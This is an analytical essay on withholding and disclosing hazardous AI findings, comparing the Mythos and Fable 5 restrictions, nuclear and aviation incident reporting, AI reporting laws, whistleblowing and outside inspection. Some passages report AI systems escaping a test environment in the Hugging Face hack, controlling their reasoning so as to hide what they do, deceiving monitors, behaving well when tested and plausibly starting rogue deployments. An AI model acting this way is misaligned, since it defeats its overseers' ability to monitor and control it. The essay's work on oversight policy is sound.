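Outsiders at first had little evidence to judge by. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie called Anthropic's examples "a highlight reel". The company had reported how often outside experts agreed with the model's severity ratings for the flaws, but not how often the model reported flaws that didn't exist. Schneier and Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but objected to one company deciding whose software was protected first. Fifty large organisations also lack the expertise to check everything from medical devices to regional banks' software.

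The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model for itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target.

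Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence two months after the announcement. It estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausibly three to 13) on tests that mostly measure exploiting flaws. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws on record at 21 large organisations rose in May to 262% above the 2025 average, but Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, so more searching could explain much of the rise. When the maintainers of curl, which is very heavily checked software, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

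Sceptics pointed out that small, cheap models could recognise some of the same flaws. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* replies that those models had detailed hints, such as which parts of the code to examine. These hints spared the models much of the work of finding a flaw.

Anthropic's warning has therefore held up better than OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, at least on exploiting flaws. We don't know how many attacks the restriction prevented, but it gave defenders time. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company invited about 150 more organisations to join. Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models within six to 12 months, so the defenders' advantage would be temporary.

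The condition for ending the restriction was vaguer. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards" that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. Within ten days it released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5, the restricted model's successor. Anthropic said that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a general way around them. That is substantial evidence, but outsiders had no fixed standard for "highly robust" to compare it with.

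### Restrictions from the US government

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company responded by switching both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter gave no details of the danger. Officials had described one way around Fable's safeguards, but only verbally. Anthropic said the technique revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

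Lawfare also gives the government's account. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An independent laboratory could have tested much of this disagreement by giving the same task to other models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* reports that Anthropic ran such a test and that weaker models reproduced the results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the test's result, but the government gave outsiders no evidence that would have let them reject it.

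The department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again about two weeks later and settled the dispute on 30 June. Anthropic promised to report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, and it trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The filter may have made Fable somewhat safer. But as Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* points out, the department kept the right to restore the controls and did not define when it would.

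OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was a similar but milder case. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices cited security concerns and asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. About 20 organisations got access on 26 June. OpenAI accepted the request but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

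OpenAI gave outsiders some evidence about the model. It said that in tests on two web browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had found flaws and parts of an attack but had not built a complete, working attack. The model therefore fell below the company's critical threshold for hacking. The system card also contained less flattering results. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that Sol, when told to control its written reasoning, succeeded about three times as often as its predecessor (1.3% against 0.4%). This ability could help a model hide what it is doing.

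The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July. Axios reported that the administration had given it a "green light", but a White House official said no permission was needed and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, replies in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that companies had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It accepts, though, that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

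The delay lasted only 13 days, so it probably did little harm. We can't say whether it did any good, because the administration had told its testers to pause their public reports that month. In July OpenAI disclosed that Sol was one of the two models behind the Hugging Face hack. Both had escaped from a test environment, and limits on customers do nothing to prevent such an escape.

### What became of the early proposals

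AI researchers had been discussing how to handle dangerous results since at least 2018, when a report on the malicious use of AI recommended assessing risks before publication and sharing some work only with trusted groups. Crootof wanted researchers to weigh ten factors, including whether people harmed by a system would ever find out. She also worried that companies would use safety as a pretext for protecting their business, so she proposed that they reveal what a system could do and why they were withholding it. Others could then judge whether the reasons were credible.

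Partnership on AI suggested that researchers could delay publication by waiting until safeguards were ready, releasing their work in stages, announcing a release date in advance, or setting a date to reconsider. It also suggested a pool of outside experts who would sign confidentiality agreements and advise on difficult cases. In 2023, *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, proposed that AI companies set up internal boards to review catastrophic risks. It also suggested storing sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories, much like the sealed notes at the Académie des sciences.

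By 2026 companies were using staged releases, trusted partners and internal risk reviews for their strongest models. These practices mostly left decisions to the company. Announced release dates, fixed dates for reconsidering decisions, and outside panels with a say in them had not become normal. Academic conferences took a different approach, and NeurIPS, one of the largest in AI, began asking for statements on social impact in 2020 but replaced them with a checklist the following year.

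Many of the early proposals assumed that release was irreversible, as it is for a paper or downloadable weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It can therefore be a little less cautious than the flu researchers, though it still can't undo an attack already carried out with the model.

### What separates the better cases

| Case | Public reasons | Independent review | Access for outside checkers | End of the restriction |
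|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | A large meeting, mostly of scientists in the field | No results were secret | The pause ran until the meeting |
| Bird flu papers | Yes | An expert board | Planned, but never set up | No date |
| Botulinum type H | Yes | Officials advised, but nobody repeated the tests first | Slow | When an antitoxin existed |
| GPT-2 | Yes | None with a say in the decision | Selected partners, and others could copy the model | No date, but regular steps |
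| Mythos Preview | Yes | Government and private testers | Testers and about 50 partners | When safeguards were strong enough |
| Fable 5 order | No details in the letter | None in public | Anthropic saw one demonstration | No date |
| GPT-5.6 preview | "Security concerns" only | Government testers | About 20 approved organisations | "Coming weeks" |

Seven well-known cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, but the type H case suggests that public reasons are of limited use when nobody else can test them. The Californian team explained its reasons clearly and was still wrong for 20 months. Independent review also works better when reviewers can examine the evidence themselves, as the British institute did with Mythos Preview.

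An expiry date on secrecy should require whoever is withholding a result to release it or publicly justify a further delay. Requiring release regardless would be reckless if, for example, a company had no way to stop criminals from using a hacking model. Flu researchers promised a 60-day pause in January 2012 and waited a year, but because they had named a date, everyone could see that they had missed it.

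Anthropic's latest restriction has no end date and is to last until the company's filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the decision in a public essay. If Anthropic doesn't say beforehand how good the filters must be, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it ended the pause because the filters had improved or because a competitor was catching up.

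## Can hazards be reported without revealing the method?

Companies can usually report a hazard without revealing how their technology works, because a warning rarely has to include the design. The American nuclear and airline industries both built systems for sharing such warnings, each after an accident that resembled an earlier near miss elsewhere.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the water that carried heat away from its reactor. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. The valve was on top of the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. As water flowed towards the opening, the level in the tank rose even though the reactor as a whole was losing water. The operators took the rising level to mean that the reactor had enough water, so they cut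 back the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they stopped the leak by closing a second valve. The plant was running at only 9% power, so the mistake did no serious harm.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the reactor's maker, Babcock & Wilcox, both investigated, but neither told other plants what the operators should have done. An NRC publication listed the incident as a "valve malfunction" and did not mention that the operators had cut back the pumps. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have damaged the fuel, but the company did not act on it. An engineer at another utility spotted the problem independently and wrote to the company, which took nine months to reply and did not tell its customers. An NRC inspector spent about five months trying to interest the agency in the problem, then went to two of the commissioners,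 who met him a week before the accident.

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve of this kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same maker. The operators saw the water level rise and cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and they did not realise for more than two hours that it was still open. Much of the core overheated and was badly damaged. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan, who had been shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, attributes the operators' actions to their training. The plant released little radiation, and the presidential commission investigating the accident expected no detectable rise in cancer, but it put the cost at $1 billion or more.

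Several people had understood the danger at Davis-Besse and reported it. The incident wasn't kept secret, but nobody had a clear duty to warn other plants. Even if a warning had reached Three Mile Island, the staff might have missed it. The person there who reviewed reports from other plants often took months to get to them, and the training department held one two-hour class a year on what other plants had learned.

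### How nuclear plants inspect one another

After the accident, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) describes how it worked. INPO inspected each plant about every 17 months against standards stricter than the law required. It also reviewed incidents at all the plants and warned its members about any that could happen elsewhere. It had no legal authority and relied on pressure from other utilities. A poor rating could also affect a plant's insurance, according to a 2011 presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

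INPO kept its reports confidential. It gave its inspection reports to its members and a utility-sponsored insurer. NRC inspectors had to read them but could not take copies or use them as a basis for regulatory action. INPO told GAO that if it published its findings, plant staff would be less candid and utilities would aim only to meet the legal minimum. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit let the NRC keep INPO's reports from the public. The court distinguished information that companies volunteer from information that the government requires, so a purely voluntary system may leave the public with less right to see the results.

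This confidentiality sometimes kept safety information from the public. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. In one case, relief valves at three plants had the wrong settings. The other utilities knew, but there was no public notice for people who lived near the plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry.

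An anti-nuclear group later obtained some of INPO's confidential reports and compared them with the NRC's public ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the NRC's reports mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings that INPO had found. For example, INPO listed 35 problems with operator training, while the NRC listed 13. The NRC replied that INPO also looked at matters unrelated to safety. That would explain some of the gap, though operator training does seem related to safety.

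According to the presentation published by CSIS, a typical plant had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the 1980s and none three decades later, while its output rose from 63% to 91% of capacity. Regulation and experience also changed over that period, so the improvement can't all be attributed to INPO. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect and attributed fewer unplanned shutdowns to it. The NRC's current chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

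Utilities accept this because an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives this shared risk as the reason they committed to INPO. Most also had little to lose by helping each other, since they sold electricity in different areas.

Newer companies are less convinced. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers, though others were considering it. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, and Nieh has justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture.

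AI companies share some of the utilities' fear, because a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict rules for all of them. But they compete for the same customers, so sharing a lesson can directly help a rival. Their closest equivalent to INPO, the Frontier Model Forum, does not inspect its members, though they agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities.

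### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instruction in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United told its own pilots about the near miss, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

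The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted crews to report such incidents, but it also punishes them for breaking rules. So it asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites reports from pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else who notices a problem.

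According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days avoids a fine or a suspended licence, though the FAA can still record the violation. The pilot must have broken the rule unintentionally and had no other violation in the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or conduct that shows the pilot is not competent to fly.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter for details. NASA then cuts off the strip with the reporter's name and sends it back as proof that the reporter filed. It removes other identifying details and destroys the original, so it has no file to hand over if a court or the FAA asks later. Many of the anonymous reports go into a public database, and a monthly newsletter prints excerpts.

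NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, but it sends alerts to those who can. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that was hard to identify in bad weather. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250. NASA says the system helped bring about a 1981 rule against distracting pilots at critical stages of a flight, but that the number of accidents the system has prevented is "unknowable".

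The number of reports is a poor guide to how safe flying is. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights, and then rose again. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often mistake the database for a representative sample. Reporting is voluntary, so nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

Under-reporting is a bigger problem for counting incidents than for discovering hazards. Suppose that one in five crews confused by a runway sign reports it. If the sign confuses ten crews, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If it confuses only one crew, the chance is 20%. Voluntary reporting is therefore less reliable for rare problems than for recurring ones, and the rare ones may include the most dangerous failures of AI models.

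### What AI developers have to report

The aviation system rewards individuals for reporting near misses, whereas the new rules for frontier AI mostly penalise companies for failing to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must also publish a framework explaining how they manage severe risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

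| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer reports | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of the risks from using its models internally | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents, its full safety framework and a report on each model |
| Who receives the reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
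| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| What the public sees | The framework, a report on each new model, and a yearly anonymous summary of incidents | The framework and the office's yearly reports | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage the risks |

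Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the New York and California laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

The White House accord of September 2026 brings in auditors sooner but is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no fine. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check against. The accord will help the public more if the auditors are free to publish what they find.

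These rules require companies to disclose very little about their methods. A company can report that its model deceived the people monitoring it without explaining how it trained the model. SB 53 also lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

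A larger weakness is that California's definition of an incident leaves out most near misses. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI equivalent of Davis-Besse, where nobody was hurt, might not qualify. The EU code is broader because it also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and the Hugging Face hack would fit that category more easily than any of California's.

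The penalties also differ. A company with $20 billion in revenue risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation in California, but up to $600 million in Europe. California's fine may still matter because of the publicity, though DuPont could afford a much larger one.

Penalties for failing to report incidents also give companies little reason to look for them. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly will have less to report. The state partly addresses this by requiring the largest developers to send it regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries cover unreleased models, which system cards often miss, but the public doesn't see them.

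### Protection for staff who speak out

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has left something out of a report. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports at OpenAI, had also left the company and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

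Outsiders can learn from a public resignation that a well-informed person is worried, but usually not exactly why. Former employees often remain bound by confidentiality agreements, and they can no longer see new test results. In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. If many do, the companies may face more pressure to change, but fewer of the remaining staff will be inclined to report a hazard.

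SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so that they can report concerns without resigning. They can tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

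The Californian protection is narrow. It may not cover a contractor, or an engineer who works on something else and happens to see an alarming result. It also doesn't cover going to a newspaper, which finally ended the Tuskegee study. Other laws protect some of these people, but many of those laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and a company can take a large risk with AI without breaking any law.

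*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests paying whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects from the companies they report, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But 30% of a $1 million fine is $300,000. That would not persuade many researchers whose shares in an AI company are worth millions, so the rewards would need to come from larger fines or separate funding.

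### Deciding who sees the evidence

Reporting laws require companies to disclose incidents, but outsiders may also need the evidence behind a company's claim that its model is safe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level disclosure ladder. Navaie compares it to the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and side effects but not how they make the drug. The table applies the ladder to a test that shows how a model can evade its monitors.

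| Level | What the researcher might release |
|---|---|
| Public | The full test, the code and the results |
| Public with redactions | The results, without the prompts that trigger the behaviour |
| Controlled access | The prompts as well, but only to vetted outsiders who can repeat the test |
| Delayed release | A notice that the finding exists and why the details must wait, followed by the details once the risk is lower |

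A committee, including the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert on the subject, would have to approve each restriction. They would write down who could misuse the material, how likely and how harmful that would be, whether redaction would solve the problem, which level applies, and when to reconsider. Each member would sign a public log entry. Anyone could appeal, and at least half the members hearing the appeal would have to be new.

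This would give decisions to withhold a model a clear end date and a route for appeal, which the cases in the previous section often lacked. The lead researcher's seat on the committee is a weak point because that person may want to hide an embarrassing result. If the subject is proprietary, a company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team, but it would still need at least one named outside reviewer for claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk.

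Navaie also provides some evidence that AI safety research needs more checking. In a pilot sample of ten papers, none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its main claim. But only one person assessed the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tried something close to the controlled-access level with whole companies. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge (summarised in METR's *Progress Report*, 2026). The public learned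 of a serious hazard in secret models without being told how to build those models.

Ajeya Cotra, who ran the project at METR, describes its limits in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). Each question to the companies had to have an obvious connection to the risk that a model might act against its developer. METR could ask whether any models reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said no. But it could not ask them to describe their training in detail, which might have uncovered a danger nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies decided what METR had to redact. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence. When they could talk to a wider group, other researchers raised new considerations.

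### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, proposes far more openness in *Plan A*, its recommendation for how the United States should handle very powerful AI. The United States and China would regulate frontier AI together, and under "total research transparency" they would let each other see all AI research. Roughly, anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Customer data would stay private, and model weights would be inaccessible even to the researchers.

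Cotra thinks this would make AI much easier to govern. Outside scientists could discuss the facts freely from the start, without having to guess in advance which ones mattered. Once people agreed that a practice was dangerous, they could check whether a company was still doing it. Researchers at rival companies would be especially good at noticing, since they have the expertise and a reason to complain. A company would also find it harder to build a hidden loyalty to itself into a model that governments or armies rely on.

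Plan A does not try to separate hazards from methods, and Cotra accepts that this makes it very hard to achieve. The companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop. She considers that system second best, even though she has a professional interest in it.

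The case for Plan A also depends on the agreement with China working. If both countries can reliably stop dangerous projects, sharing methods is less dangerous because nobody can use them to race ahead. Without such an agreement, Bostrom's objection that sharing leaves the leader less time for safety still applies. Companies therefore could not safely adopt this part of Plan A on their own.

### What chemical weapons inspectors can see

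Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, face a similar problem. They have to check that chemical plants are not making weapons without exposing the plants' trade secrets. During the most intrusive inspections, a country may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. When inspectors analyse a sample, they can set the software to show only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so they learn whether the sample contains a nerve agent but not what else the factory makes.

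Scher suggests a similar method for AI, in which an AI model would read all of a company's research code and report to human inspectors only whether it had found something forbidden. Scher wants to enforce a ban on certain research, but the same method could check whether a company had reported all its dangerous test results. It would work only if the inspectors could be sure that the company had submitted all its code and nobody had tampered with the reviewing model.

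Inspectors under the convention can also interview staff, which helps when documents are incomplete. Any member country can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another, and the other country can't refuse. No country has used this right. The possibility may deter some cheating, but governments may be reluctant to make a serious accusation on incomplete evidence. An AI regulator that could inspect only after accusing a company might face the same difficulty, so routine visits would probably be more useful. Scher gives the example of the NRC's resident inspectors, who work full-time at American nuclear plants.

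### Would outside inspection be worth it?

AI companies can reasonably worry that inspectors will leak their secrets. An organisation that sees confidential material from four rivals is an attractive target for spies, and its staff may later work for one of them. Inspectors can reduce the risk by reading documents on the company's premises without taking copies, as the NRC's inspectors did with INPO's reports. They often don't need to see the most valuable information. Blaze, for example, found the flaw in the Clipper chip without seeing its cipher.

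Inspection also takes time and money. METR needed months to cover four companies, and by the time a report like that appears, the companies may be using newer models. Inspectors can save effort by checking a random sample, and Navaie suggests choosing some claims for verification by lottery. Suppose a company makes 50 safety claims in a year and three are false. If inspectors check ten at random, they have about a 50% chance of finding at least one false claim, and if they check 25, the chance is about 88%. The company doesn't know which claims the inspectors will choose, so it has a reason to be careful with all of them. Inspection may also pay for itself. An INPO executive told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs a plant roughly $10 million.

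An inspector who depends on a company may be reluctant to criticise it. The six companies in the White House accord will hire their own auditors, and METR can see confidential evidence only if companies agree. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a partial solution. Industrial plants there used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that auditors were more truthful, and plants polluted less, when the auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked for accuracy. A government could assign AI auditors in the same way, though far fewer firms have the skills to audit AI.

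False reassurance is the hardest problem to solve. Shortly before the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC's main inspector for the reactor inspected it by reading records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment. In September 2017, international inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Less than six months later, somebody used a Russian-designed nerve agent in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed Russia. The inspectors had been right about the declared weapons, but they could not confirm that there were no others.

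AI makes this harder, because a model may behave well when it detects a test. Navaie therefore wants outside reviewers to make safety claims easier to check, without certifying that a model is safe. An auditor could state which models and records the company had provided, what the company had refused to show, and which dangers nobody had tested for. Readers would then know what the auditor had not seen. People who lived near a nuclear plant seldom got that kind of information from the NRC's public reports.
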